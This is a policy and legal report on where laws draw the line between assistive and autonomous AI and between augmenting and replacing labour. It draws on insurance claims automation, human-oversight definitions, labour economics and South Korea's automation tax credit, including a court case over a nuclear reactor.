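# Drawing Legal Lines Between Assistive and Autonomous AI Systems

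## What the line is for and what it can be drawn on

Many laws and proposals treat AI that helps a person differently from AI that replaces the person or acts alone. A medical program may not need official approval before sale if a doctor can check its advice. A firm may lose a tax credit on machines that eliminate jobs. A person denied a bank loan may have a right to contest the decision if no human took part in it. In each case a legal test, here called a classification line, puts a system, an investment or a decision into one of two legal classes. The line is hard to draw because the same system can fairly be described as both helping and replacing a person.

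A hypothetical insurer has five clerks who settle small household claims. Each clerk handles 40 claims in an eight-hour day, which allows twelve minutes per claim. The insurer then installs a system that reads the file, checks the policy and drafts a decision with reasons. A clerk approves, changes or rejects each draft, and the insurer issues no decision without that clerk's approval. One clerk can now clear all 200 daily claims, at two minutes and 24 seconds each, and the insurer no longer needs the other four.

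The system is assistive in the sense that a clerk decides every claim. It also replaces most of the clerks. If the remaining clerk approves 199 of 200 drafts unchanged, a claimant could fairly call the system autonomous in practice, but the approval log would look the same if the clerk read every file carefully and the drafts were good.

The insurer Allianz runs something close to this in Australia. Its *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which since July 2025 has processed claims of up to A$500 for food that spoils in a power cut. The work is divided among seven AI agents, which are programs that plan and carry out steps of a task on their own. Six of them plan the workflow, guard the data, check the coverage, match the claim to weather records, look for fraud and work out the payment. The seventh writes a summary for a claims professional, who decides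 whether to pay. The file reaches that person in under five minutes, and Allianz says processing and settlement time has fallen by 80%. The company says the time saved can go to harder cases.

Allianz Partners, the same group's travel insurance and assistance unit, is cutting 1,500 to 1,800 jobs and has cited AI as a reason, according to Claims Journal's *Allianz Unit to Cut as Many as 1,800 Jobs...* (2026). Those jobs are in a different business, so the cuts are not evidence about Nemo. In claims work, Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Entry-level adjuster hiring falls as insurers turn to AI* that postings for junior adjusters have fallen 50% since early 2024. Postings fall for many reasons, but one would expect this drop if systems like the one in the example were spreading.

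### Two distinctions that debate runs together

Whether a use of AI augments or substitutes for labour does not determine whether the system is assistive or autonomous, or vice versa. An augmenting use raises the value of a worker's labour in the tasks the worker keeps, while a substituting use performs a task that an employer used to pay someone to do. An assistive system produces output that a person uses in a task or decision that remains the person's own, while an autonomous system completes the task or decision without a person acting on each case.

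| | Augmenting use | Substituting use |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive system | A tool flags points that a claims adjuster might miss, and the adjuster decides | The drafting system: one clerk approves what five clerks used to decide |
| Autonomous system | Emergency braking stops a delivery van before the driver can react, and the driver goes on driving | Software handles a routine pet-insurance claim with no clerk on the file |

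Allianz uses both the flagging tool and the pet-insurance software. The flagging tool is its Insurance Copilot, and the handler verifies the information and makes the final decision. In 2025, 49.7% of German pet claims went through fully automated processing, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*.

The top left cell is the least secure of the four. A tool that makes each adjuster better may also let the insurer employ fewer adjusters, and economists who model a job as a bundle of tasks do not assume that higher productivity raises wages or hiring. Workers can also lose out when headcount doesn't fall. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, imagine a tool that directs aircraft technicians so closely that anyone handy with a screwdriver could do the work. A technician still works on every aircraft, and the airline might hire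 more of them, but their pay falls because the skill is no longer scarce.

Which distinction a law needs depends on its purpose. A tax break meant to protect jobs needs the distinction in the table's columns, while a law meant to protect a patient or a claimant needs the one in the rows. A statute that uses the wrong distinction can fail at its purpose. For example, requiring a human to approve each claim would not save any of the four clerks' jobs, and a claimant could not learn from a count of the insurer's staff whether anyone had read the file.

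Research on AI and work has the same problem, because the words "automation" and "augmentation" carry several meanings. Anthropic (2026) sorts conversations with its Claude models into five types (directive, feedback loop, task iteration, validation and learning) and groups them under those two headings. The headings describe the pattern of a conversation, so someone who polishes an advertisement with Claude over ten rounds may count as "augmentation" even if a copywriter lost the commission. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) uses Anthropic's data to challenge the picture of AI as a "job killer", citing a 78.7% share of "augmentation". That share cannot support the conclusion, because it measures exchanges with a chatbot, not employment. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) counts a step as automated when its output feeds straight into another AI step rather than going to a human. Because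 that definition does not match Anthropic's, the paper's empirical analysis pools the two labels and treats both as work that AI carried out.

### In the loop and on the loop

Lawyers and engineers usually describe a person's part in a decision as being "in" or "on" the loop, and they use both phrases loosely. Baum and Laux (2026) define them exactly in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*. A human is in the loop when the process cannot produce a decision without that human's contribution, and on the loop when the process produces decisions by default but the human can step in to prevent or change one. Baum and Laux compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch.

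In the example, no draft goes out unless the clerk acts. If the insurer changed one setting, each draft would go out at five o'clock unless the clerk objected. The clerk would have the same screen, files and power to say no, but doing nothing would now let the draft go out instead of holding it back. Baum and Laux argue that this is a difference in kind, and for a legal test they seem right. A widely used engineering scale of automation puts the two arrangements on neighbouring steps, as if the difference were one of degree.

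Being in the loop guarantees very little, though. On these definitions, a compulsory sign-off puts a person in the loop even if they click "approve" without reading. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared monitor on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory approver in it. This is why some laws on automated decisions set a standard of meaningful involvement, and why an assistive system needs a gate but must also leave the decision to the person.

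Companies do not keep to the definitions. Allianz uses "human-in-the-loop" for designated staff who monitor a system and can intervene, which is the role of a switch. One of its two accounts of the Australian system says a professional makes every payout decision, while the other says only that potential rejections go to experienced handlers. Both can be true, but a regulator who had only the second would not know whether a person must also sign off on approvals.

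The answer also depends on where one process ends and the next begins. Baum and Laux describe a car that needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. Whether "the car" has a human in the loop therefore has no single answer. Similarly, in Nemo, a person decides on the payout, but the fraud check, which may well shape that decision, runs without one. A statute therefore has to specify which decision it means.

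### What a legal test can rest on

A legislature can draw the line using roughly six kinds of fact, which differ in who holds the evidence and when that evidence exists.

| Basis of the test | In the claims example | Who holds the evidence | When it exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of equipment | Whether the software appears on an official list | Seller and buyer, in invoices and specifications | At purchase |
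| Activity | Whether the work of building the system qualifies, for instance as research | The firm, in project records | During the project, though officials may see it only at an audit |
| Declared purpose | Whether the manual describes drafts for a clerk to review | The maker | Before sale |
| Person's role in each case | Whether a clerk must approve, and what the clerk can see and change | The maker for the design, the insurer for staffing and procedure | Design before sale, practice after installation |
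| Actual use | How many drafts go out unchanged, and after how many seconds | The insurer, and often the company that runs the model | After weeks or months of operation |
| Outcome | Clerks' jobs and pay, and wrongly refused claims | Employers, tax authorities and claimants | After months or years |

Early evidence is easy to obtain and consists mostly of documents. Late evidence is closer to what legislatures care about, but it often arrives after the decision it should inform. For example, Eurofound, the EU agency that keeps a public record of large restructurings, lists the Allianz Partners job cuts as announced on 26 November 2025 and expected to end on 25 May 2027. A tax office that wanted to know the effect on jobs before granting a credit would have to wait eighteen months for the final count, and then work out how many of the jobs would have been lost anyway.

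Declared purpose, which the law calls intended purpose, is the use that a maker states for a product in its labelling, instructions and marketing. Its advantage is that it exists before anyone can come to harm. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) objects that it suits AI agents badly, because an agent works out its own steps toward a goal and the developer cannot foresee them. This objection is strong for an agent with a web browser and a company's passwords, but weaker for a claims system that can only read a file and write a draft.

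Evidence of actual use answers much of this, but regulators rarely have it. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) compared use of Claude through its chatbot with use through the programming interface (API), through which other companies' software calls the model. Through the API, 77% of the records showed automation in Anthropic's sense and 12% showed augmentation. In the chatbot, the split was nearly even. A regulator can therefore infer little from a model's name about how people use it. This matters most for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and are not built for a single declared use. Anthropic could make the comparison because the traffic runs through its own systems, but an insurance regulator would have to ask for the data.

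### Two kinds of error, and two ways to write the test

A legal line can cover a system that the law has no reason to cover (false inclusion) or miss one that it should cover (false exclusion). Suppose a legislature wants to tax AI that replaces workers and defines it as AI that acts without human approval. The tax would apply to a delivery van's emergency brake, which replaces no worker, and miss a claims system that displaced four clerks but still needs human approval.

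Osmond and Jego find both errors at once in their survey of eleven official and academic frameworks that bear on agentic AI, which carries out many steps by itself. One of their examples is the G7's focus on the most advanced models. A very large model that only writes text in reply to a single request takes no action, while a small, older model that runs in a repeating cycle and can write to a live database may do a great deal. A test based on how advanced the model is would include the first and miss the second, which is a mistake at least if its aim is to find systems that act. The G7 had other risks in mind too, so the criticism applies more to borrowing its definition for this purpose than to the G7 itself.

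Drafters also choose between rules and standards. A rule fixes in advance what counts, such as "a named employee must approve every refusal". A standard states the aim, such as "a person must be meaningfully involved", and leaves an official or a court to decide later what meets it. Anyone can quickly check the rule against a log, but a clerk who approves refusals without reading them still satisfies it. That clerk would fail the standard, but applying it means finding out what the clerk understood, had time to consider and was free to change, and two officials may disagree about the answer.

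*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes the same choice for the human oversight that the EU's AI Act requires of high-risk systems. The options range from a checklist that an auditor works through to experiments that test whether overseers catch errors. The checklist is straightforward but may do little to reduce risk. The experiments produce real evidence, but they need people trained in such studies, so it is hard to imagine every small insurer running them.

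### What "reliable" means

In the rest of this report, a classification line is reliable if different assessors reach the same answer on the same facts, firms cannot easily game it, and its answers remain valid as products change.

California's inventories give direct evidence of how consistently agencies apply a legal definition. A 2023 state law requires an annual inventory of high-risk systems that "assist or replace human discretionary decisions" with legal or similarly significant effects, and each agency judges its own systems. In California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), 198 of 204 agencies had responded and none reported such a system. A year later, under the same definition, California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) listed six in use. Another six agencies had reported systems but withdrew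 them after a second look. KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) pointed out that the state had failed to report some of the listed systems the year before.

The statute covers systems that assist human decisions as well as systems that replace them, so the agencies did not have to tell the two apart, but they still could not settle which systems belonged on the list. The California Department of Technology checked entries partly by asking whether a system's output led to an immediate decision or fed into a fuller review, which is close to the distinction the statute had made unnecessary. The final list is broad. It includes a prison needs assessment whose results counsellors may override, and a risk score that the corrections department cannot change once the computer has produced it. Prisoners who receive the top value on that score are barred from certain re-entry programmes.

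Gaming means changing a label, a document or a nominal procedure to get better legal treatment without changing what the system does. For example, an insurer with fully automated payments could hire one clerk to approve claims in batches of 200. Under a rule that classifies systems by whether a human approves the output, that hire would change the system's class from autonomous to assistive.

The line loses its stability through boundary drift, which happens when a system crosses the line, or the line itself moves, while the statute stays the same. If the insurer in the example replaces its model with a better one, the clerk will find less to correct and may soon spend ten seconds on a draft instead of two minutes, even though the manual, the contract and the approval button haven't changed. Drift can also run away from automation. Anthropic found in February 2026 that the share of automation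 in its API traffic had dropped sharply since its previous report, which covered November 2025.

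## Whether a technology augments or replaces workers

A legislature that wants to protect jobs would ideally classify a technology by its effect on jobs. Economists' standard model of this effect explains why it depends so much on who buys the technology, and why an official can learn so little about it by examining the product.

### Tasks, displacement and new tasks

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) treats production as a set of tasks. Making a shirt, for example, involves design, spinning yarn, weaving, dyeing, accounting, transport and sales. A firm does each task with either labour or capital, which includes software. The model places tasks on a line of length one, ordered by how well people do them compared with machines. Capital does every task up to a point I, and people do the rest, up to the end of the line at N. Automation raises I, so capital takes over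 tasks that people used to do. New tasks raise N and give people more to do, while the oldest tasks drop off the other end because the line's length is fixed.

The basic expression for labour demand is:

**Wage bill = value added × labour share**

The wage bill is the total employers pay for labour. A change in it can reflect a change in jobs, pay or both. In the simplest version of the model, where each task takes a fixed share of spending, the labour share is N − I.

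Automation lowers costs, which raises value added (the productivity effect), but it also moves tasks to capital, which lowers the labour share (the displacement effect). Suppose an industry has value added of $100 million and people do 60% of the tasks, so the wage bill is $60 million. Software then takes over another 10% of the tasks, and the labour share drops to 50%. Value added must rise to $120 million to keep the wage bill at $60 million. If value added reaches only $105 million, the wage bill falls to $52.5 million, while at $130 million it rises to $65 million.

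Acemoglu and Restrepo worry less about brilliant machines than about "so-so technologies", such as automated customer service, which displace people but save little money. The saving depends on local wages, so the same machine can raise labour demand where workers are scarce and expensive and reduce it where wages are low.

New tasks have a productivity effect too, but they also raise the labour share (the reinstatement effect), so in the model they always increase labour demand. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that in the United States, displacement cut labour demand by 0.48% a year between 1947 and 1987, while reinstatement added 0.47%. Between 1987 and 2017 the figures were 0.70% and 0.35%. They infer these figures from changes in industries' labour shares that wages and capital costs cannot explain. The method assumes competitive markets, so it would count a fall in the labour share caused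 by weaker unions as automation. The estimates also describe whole industries over decades, and nobody could produce them for a single product.

### One tool, opposite results

Suppose a trade sells 1,000 units a year and each takes one hour of labour. A new tool cuts the time to 0.6 hours. If sales stay the same, the trade needs only 600 hours of labour. To keep all 1,000 hours of work, it would have to sell about 1,667 units.

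Whether sales grow that much depends on how far the price falls and how strongly buyers respond. Economists call this response the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is constant, the new total is 600 hours × (old price ÷ new price)^elasticity. The table assumes the tool is free and firms pass the whole saving on to customers.

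| Elasticity of demand | Hours if labour is the whole cost (price falls 40%) | Hours if labour is half the cost (price falls 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 775 | 671 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 750 |
| 1.5 | 1,291 | 839 |
| 2.5 | 2,152 | 1,048 |

At an elasticity of 1.5, the same tool raises hours by 29% in one trade and cuts them by 16% in the other. If firms kept the saving as profit, the price would not change and hours would be 600 in every cell.

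As Brynjolfsson (2022) notes in *The Turing Trap*, jet engines greatly increased the passenger-miles that a pilot could fly in an hour, and airlines ended up employing more pilots, evidently because demand for air travel grew even more. Demand for insurance claims handling is probably much less responsive, because processing claims faster does not increase the number of losses that people need to claim for.

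An official can learn from the invoice what the tool does, and perhaps how many hours it saves. But the elasticity, labour's share of costs and the firm's pricing are facts about the buyer's market, and the seller may not know any of them. A test based on the effect on jobs would have to classify the same product differently for different buyers, and reclassify it when the market changed.

A narrower test is possible at purchase, based on which tasks the tool will take over from people. In the task model, such a transfer lowers labour's share of the industry's income regardless of how demand responds. A law meant to protect labour's share could reasonably use this test, but not one meant to protect jobs, because the wage bill may still rise.

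### The case for favouring augmentation

The argument for steering AI toward augmentation begins with what makes labour valuable. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, a worker's expertise commands high pay if it is both necessary and scarce. US school crossing guards earn about $40,000 a year and air traffic controllers about $145,000. Both keep traffic apart, but crossing guards' expertise is not scarce, because almost any able-bodied adult can learn the job in three days.

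The next premise is that technologies differ in what they do to the value of expertise. Acemoglu and colleagues distinguish five types.

| Type of technology | Example | Effect on the value of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Uncertain, because faster work can lower the price of the job |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Uncertain, for the same reason |
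| Automation | A robot installs the cable | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | A pulse oximeter lets a medical technician take a reading that once needed a blood test | Rises for newcomers, may fall for those who did the work before |
| New task-creating | Fibre-optic networks need people to plan and install them | Rises |

They call only the last type "unambiguously pro-worker". Using a labour-augmenting technology is therefore not always an augmenting use. The electrician with the better tool works faster, but if the price of cabling falls far enough, an hour of their work is worth less than before.

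The argument also needs a reason why firms would not choose the better technology on their own. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that managers may automate to weaken the bargaining position of well-paid workers, even when this reduces total output, because shareholders get a larger share of what remains. Developers, meanwhile, keep building the automation software they already know how to sell. Both mechanisms are plausible, but the paper relies on anecdotal evidence and concedes that no authoritative estimates exist of how much AI investment goes to augmenting workers and how much to replacing them.

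Brynjolfsson adds the political premise that if machines can do most people's work, workers lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed. A government could tax the machines' owners and share out the proceeds, but the recipients would be in a weak position if the owners later wanted to stop paying. This is the trap in the essay's title, which refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. Brynjolfsson cites free trade as a precedent. Economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners went back on the deal once they had gained power. The loss of bargaining power seems to be the strongest reason not to simply automate everything and compensate workers.

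Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation creates more value than automation. If the ancient Greeks had automated all their herding, pottery and bloodletting, they would have had plenty of leisure but none of the goods or medicine invented later.

None of this requires an official to sort products into two classes, and the advocates are cautious about trying. Brynjolfsson admits in a note that telling complements from substitutes "can be trickier in practice", and prefers broad support for training and tax incentives over mandates for particular technologies. Acemoglu and colleagues compare Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their work, with Flex, the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. They guess that the two differ little technically, and attribute the difference to "intention rather than technology". They cannot rule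 out that employers will eventually use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex.

Their verdict on a search tool at the US patent office is also conditional. The same software is pro-worker if examiners use it to make comparisons that were not feasible before, but it may just save labour if they only do the same work faster.

### Who should choose, and which worker counts

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, opposes favoring technology that augments workers over technology that replaces them. In ITIF's *Top 10 Things I Disagreed With* (2023), Robert Atkinson argues that if Americans had always insisted on technology that only complements workers, the country would still have elevator operators, telephone operators and newspaper typesetters. On this view, wages rise through productivity growth, and the government's job is to help displaced workers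 find other work.

ITIF's *All Automation Is Good Automation* recommends that South Korea let companies decide whether automation enhances or replaces workers, and that the government expand its tax incentives for automation rather than cut them. These recommendations are hard to reconcile, because a tax incentive for automation already influences the companies' choice.

Atkinson also points out that US inequality fell in the 1950s and 1960s, when productivity growth from automation was at its peak. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates suggest this happened because new tasks replaced almost all the labour demand that automation removed. The period is good evidence that automation and widely shared growth can go together, but it doesn't show that they will when fewer new tasks appear. Atkinson's case also doesn't address Brynjolfsson's worry about political power, although that worry is a forecast.

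Another objection is to the categories, even if one accepts the aim. In *The Turing Transformation*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue that "one person's automation can be another's augmentation". In their model, a job consists of two tasks, one of which needs a rare skill. To illustrate with numbers that meet the model's conditions, suppose one worker has the skill, does both tasks and earns 100. Two others cannot do the skilled task well enough for a firm to hire them, and each earns 60 elsewhere. Once AI takes over the skilled task, all three can do the job, and if competition passes the gains on to workers, each earns 90.

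Total pay rises from 220 to 270 and is more equal, but the skilled worker loses 10. Judged by its effect on that worker, the AI is a substitute, but it makes the other two employable. If there were no unskilled workers to bring in, the same AI would produce no gain, and the threat of using it could still push the skilled worker's pay down.

London's taxi drivers typically studied for three or four years to memorise the city's streets. Digital maps then gave the same knowledge to anyone with a phone and, together with ride-hailing apps, let many new people drive for money. Acemoglu and colleagues calculate that drivers' average earnings in the United States fell from 67% of the economy-wide average in 2000 to 55% in 2018, while the number of drivers grew. They decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker, whereas Agrawal and colleagues give it as an example of automation that opened opportunities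 for millions. The two groups hardly disagree about the facts but classify the technology differently.

Opinion on Amazon is similarly divided. Brynjolfsson says the company reinvented the bookshop instead of automating the cashiers. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) replies that it is unclear whether the machines in Amazon's warehouses augment the workers or the other way around.

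Conflicts between groups of workers are likely to be common with AI. Bastani and Waldenström (2024), in *AI, Automation and Taxation*, describe a study of a generative AI assistant for customer support staff. The assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 14%, and nearly all of the gain went to inexperienced and less skilled workers. The tool clearly helps them, but a veteran who was paid more for being faster than newcomers has less reason to welcome it.

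In *WTF is pro-Worker AI*, Gans objects to Acemoglu and colleagues' definition of pro-worker technology. They want technology to expand what workers can do and also make expertise more valuable. But expertise is valuable partly because few people have it, so "levelling" technologies, which let more people do expert work, can reduce its value. Schools also reduce the advantage of people who are already educated, and nobody concludes that education is bad for workers. Acemoglu and colleagues could answer that they call levelling technologies ambiguous, not harmful. That is a fair defence of the economics, but it would not help a legislature much, because a tax credit reserved for technologies with no losers would still exclude tools that spread expertise as good schools do.

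### What comparisons of firms can establish

Studies that compare firms by the technology they have adopted offer the closest evidence to a test at purchase. A Bank of Korea study covered 8,771 Korean firms with at least 50 regular employees. According to Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption*, employment growth was about 2% lower at firms that had introduced robots than at those that had not, and 4.2% lower among firms with 300 or more employees. Employment grew faster at firms that had adopted AI than at firms in general, but real wages grew more slowly.

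The 2% reduction is an estimated gap between the firms that adopted robots and comparable firms. It doesn't mean that the typical adopter dismissed one worker in fifty. Employment at the adopters still grew by 0.9% on average, against 1.1% across all firms.

*The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Employment and Wages* uses data on manufacturers from the same government survey, covering 2017 to 2022. Depending on the method, employment was 3% to 5% higher at AI adopters and about 2% to 3% lower at robot adopters. With the most demanding method, the robot estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

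Adopters are unusual firms, averaging about 2,300 employees in the manufacturing data against 300 for non-adopters. The study follows the same firms over time and reweights the non-adopters to resemble the adopters, which removes permanent differences and many measured ones. These methods cannot fully rule out that a firm buys robots because it already plans to shrink. The study therefore also predicts adoption from other facts, such as whether a firm uses cloud computing and similar technologies. This works only if those technologies affect employment solely through AI and robots, which is hard to believe of cloud computing.

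The statistical model also holds each firm's sales constant. This matters because a labour-saving tool can create jobs by raising sales. The robot estimate is therefore closer to the 600 hours in the worked example, before customers respond, than to the final totals in the table. The survey behind the AI estimate counts a firm as an adopter whether it uses AI or develops it, so some of the extra employees may be engineers who build the systems.

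Comparisons of firms also leave out the effect on competitors. If an adopter grows by taking customers from a rival, AI or robots appear to increase employment even if the industry as a whole employs fewer people. This may partly explain why studies of French, Dutch, Spanish and Danish firms have linked automation to rising employment. The label "robot" is associated with fewer jobs in the Korean data and more in the European data. The label "AI" is no more reliable, since the Korean figures end in 2022 and mostly describe systems from before ChatGPT.

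### When a tax on AI becomes worthwhile

Even a legislature that knew a technology's effects would have to decide which to discourage. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) find in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* that the best policy toward AI reverses as AI improves.

Growiec and colleagues start from a standard problem in tax theory. As Bastani and Waldenström explain, a government would like to redistribute from people with high earning ability to people with low earning ability, but it can observe only what they earn. If it is too generous to low earners, people with high ability may work less and collect the benefits themselves. Growiec and colleagues apply this problem to an economy with cognitive workers, manual workers, traditional capital such as machinery, and AI. They assume that traditional capital raises cognitive workers' pay relative to manual workers'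 pay, and that AI lowers it.

Suppose manual workers earn $20 an hour and work 40 hours a week, for $800. A cognitive worker earning $40 an hour could make the same $800 in 20 hours, and might be tempted to. If AI lowers cognitive pay to $25 an hour, earning $800 takes 32 hours, so the temptation is weaker. AI therefore makes redistribution easier, and the best policy is to subsidise AI and tax traditional capital.

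Now suppose that AI becomes good enough to push cognitive pay down to $16 an hour. A cognitive worker earns $640 for 40 hours, and a manual worker could match that in 32. Manual workers now face the temptation, and more AI would strengthen it. At this stage the best policy is to tax AI and subsidise traditional capital. A universal basic income would not change either result.

Growiec and colleagues describe the turning point as the moment when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. But workers in the model cannot change type, so such moves would be a symptom of the reversal in relative pay and play no part in the proof. The paper is purely theoretical. It gives no date or wage level for the switch, and it leaves out unemployment and the loss of political power that worries Brynjolfsson. It is better evidence that the right policy can reverse than that any particular country should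 tax AI now.

Under these assumptions, AI can be either a tool that complements cognitive workers or an agent that replaces them. Whether to tax or subsidise it depends on relative pay across the economy, which inspecting the product would not reveal. A statute that correctly put AI in the favoured class at first could become wrong as AI grew more capable, even if all its definitions still worked.

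The definitions might not work either. According to the Bank of Korea study, robots and AI will become difficult to tell apart as robots with built-in AI spread. In the model, traditional capital and AI always receive opposite treatment, so a tax office that misclassified such a robot would subsidise what it meant to tax.

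## Automation defined by a list of equipment in South Korea

For years, South Korean firms could claim a tax credit on a new machine if it matched a description on an official list. This test was much simpler than one based on effects on jobs, because officials did not have to predict how the machine would change anyone's work. The credit was in Article 24 of the Restriction of Special Taxation Act, which contains many of the country's tax breaks.

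The government introduced the credit in 2002 to encourage investment that raises productivity, according to Braun's *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (2026). A firm could subtract a percentage of a machine's purchase price from its income tax and carry any unused credit forward for up to five years. It could also depreciate the machine as usual but could not claim a second investment credit for it.

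*The Welfare Effects of a Robot Tax* (Kang, Lee and Quach, 2024), as summarised by Braun, used tax returns to show that almost 25% of large Korean firms used the credit, compared with around 5% of small ones. The credit was worth roughly $430 million to manufacturers in 2019, more than all other investment credits combined.

### The cut that people called a robot tax

From 2018 the government lowered the rate by two percentage points for large and medium-sized firms and left it alone for small ones.

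| Size of firm | Rate until 2017 | Rate from 2018 | Credit on a $100,000 machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3% | 1% | Falls from $3,000 to $1,000 |
| Medium | 5% | 3% | Falls from $5,000 to $3,000 |
| Small | 7% | 7% | Stays at $7,000 |

ITIF's summary of research on the cut wrongly says that the rate for large firms fell from 7% to 3%. Seven per cent was the rate for small firms, and the rate for large firms fell by only two points. The Korea Times' *Don't tax the robot* (2025), a column that opposes such taxes, gives the rates correctly.

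Braun gives the example of a medium-sized firm that earns $400,000 before tax and spends $100,000 on automation. At a tax rate of 24%, it owes $96,000. The old credit reduced this to $91,000, and the new one reduces it to $93,000. After the credit, the equipment costs the firm $97,000 instead of $95,000, or about 2% more.

In 2017, when the cut was still a proposal, the marketing news service WARC reported an industry source's view that it was not a direct tax on robots but "a similar kind of policy". The press soon dropped the qualification. Withdrawing part of a subsidy does resemble a tax in that it raises the price of a machine. But Korea still subsidized automation quite generously after 2018. Braun compares the reduced 3% credit with a rule that lets firms write off 40% of the price immediately, which tax specialists usually consider a strong incentive. On a $100,000 asset, the credit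 and ordinary depreciation together save $22,459 in tax in present value, compared with $21,275 for the immediate write-off.

### What counted as automation

The part of the list that Braun reprints includes many kinds of equipment besides robots. The right-hand column below gives a rough judgement about each kind, but the Korean test did not depend on these judgements.

| Equipment on the list | Relation to people's work |
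|---|---|
| Workstations for computer-aided design, with printers and plotters | A designer uses them and still makes the drawing |
| Software for managing orders, deliveries and sales | May do a clerk's job, or only keep the clerk's records |
| Robot controllers | Run machines that repeat a task without a person acting each time |
| Automatic warehouses and loaders | Do storing and fetching that workers often did before |
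| Air compressors and backup power supplies | Keep other equipment running, however many people work there |
| Spinning equipment that runs at 6,000 metres a minute or more | Probably replaces a slower machine |

The same credit applied to the design workstation, which is an assistive system, and the robot, which is an autonomous one. Claimants did not have to show whether a machine displaced workers, helped them or had nothing to do with staffing. The percentage was the same whether a firm dismissed forty people after installing an automated production line or hired forty to run it.

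The list was meant to raise productivity, which a faster spinning machine does whether or not spinners lose their jobs. It is a mistake to treat the list as a definition of technology that replaces labour, as the phrase "robot tax" encourages people to do. A legislature that copied the list to tax job losses would tax plotters and miss software that does office work, unless that software fit one of the entries.

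Most entries on the list are easy to apply, which is the main advantage of an equipment test. An auditor can find a plotter on an invoice, and two auditors will rarely disagree about whether it is one. But one very broad clause covers any machine or facility with a microprocessor or numerical control system "automatically controlling the main work process or function". An official must decide which of a machine's processes is the main one and how much of the control has to be automatic.

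The clause is also open to boundary drift, because its coverage can grow without an amendment. When few machines contained a microprocessor, the wording singled out advanced equipment. Now that chips are cheap and most new industrial machinery has them, the same wording probably covers most of the equipment in a modern factory.

### Who lost part of the credit

After the impeachment of South Korea's president, a new government took office in May 2017 and began to withdraw tax breaks from large companies to reduce inequality and help smaller firms compete. Its 2018 cut to the automation credit did not distinguish between kinds of machine. Braun notes that the government reduced the credit regardless of how automated a firm already was.

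It mattered whether a firm counted as small. Its turnover had to be below a limit for its industry, starting at 80 billion won (about $72 million in 2018), and its total assets below 500 billion won. It also had to be independent, so a firm lost its small status if, for example, a corporation with assets of 500 billion won or more owned it, or if one of the firm's affiliates was too big. Other firms counted as medium-sized if their turnover over the previous three years was below 300 billion won, and as large otherwise.

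Two workshops could therefore buy the same $100,000 welding robot, employ the same number of welders, and receive different credits. An independent workshop would get $7,000, while one that belonged to a big industrial group might get $3,000 or less. Rates tiered by company size were common in Korean tax law and were not specific to automation. Deloitte's *Survey of Global Investment and Innovation Incentives* (2020) lists a credit for environmental equipment at 3%, 5% and 10% for large, medium and small companies.

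### A nuclear reactor as automated equipment

The breadth of the list mattered in a tax case involving Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power (KHNP), which operates 24 nuclear and 37 hydroelectric units. Its reactor Shin-Wolsong 2 began commercial operation in July 2015. Four years later, KHNP asked the tax office in Gyeongju for a refund because it had not received credits for productivity-enhancing and energy-saving equipment at this and several other plants. The Supreme Court of Korea's *법인세경정거부처분취소* (2025), a judgment of 14 August 2025 in case 2025두32946, sets out the sums.

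| Step | Billion won |
|---|---|
| KHNP claims for the tax years 2014 and 2015 | 82.39 |
| The tax office refunds in December 2019 | 58.91 |
| The tax office refuses | 23.48 |
| Part of the refusal at issue in the judgment | 12.42 |
| The courts find that the tax office wrongly refused | 6.97 |
| The courts find that the tax office rightly refused | 5.44 |

The whole claim was worth about $63 million at 1,300 won to the dollar. The tax office refused some items because it did not accept them as eligible equipment, such as the containment vessel, the air conditioning, and the safety and waste facilities. It also refused costs that belonged to the neighbouring reactor, Shin-Wolsong 1. The 12.42 billion won in the judgment concerned indirect costs of Shin-Wolsong 2, including interest on money borrowed during construction and the cost of trial runs.

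To decide about those costs, the Daegu High Court first had to determine which equipment was eligible. It reasoned that the plant's design relies on automated equipment and microprocessor-based controls to generate power, so machinery such as the reactor and the turbine generator counted as productivity-enhancing facilities. The Supreme Court of Korea found no error in this reasoning and dismissed both sides' appeals.

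The result is reasonable given the wording of the list, because microprocessors do control the main process of a modern reactor. But it's hard to say which workers a reactor replaces, and few people who heard that Korea subsidised "automation" would think of a nuclear power station.

The courts were much stricter about costs. Because the credit is a considerable privilege, the Supreme Court of Korea held that it must stay within its purpose, and that only spending which corresponds directly to acquiring the eligible equipment counts. Costs that merely accompany the purchase, or contribute to it indirectly, do not. The judgment tells officials to weigh these points together:

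- whether the firm spent the money in order to acquire the eligible equipment
- whether it would have been difficult to acquire the equipment without that spending
- whether reliable contracts and accounts separate the spending from money spent for other purposes, on a reasonable basis

KHNP therefore won only the share of the interest and trial-run costs that corresponded to the automated machinery. It would have fared better under ordinary corporate tax law, which values an asset that a company builds at its production cost plus incidental expenses. The High Court refused to apply that definition because the two statutes have different purposes.

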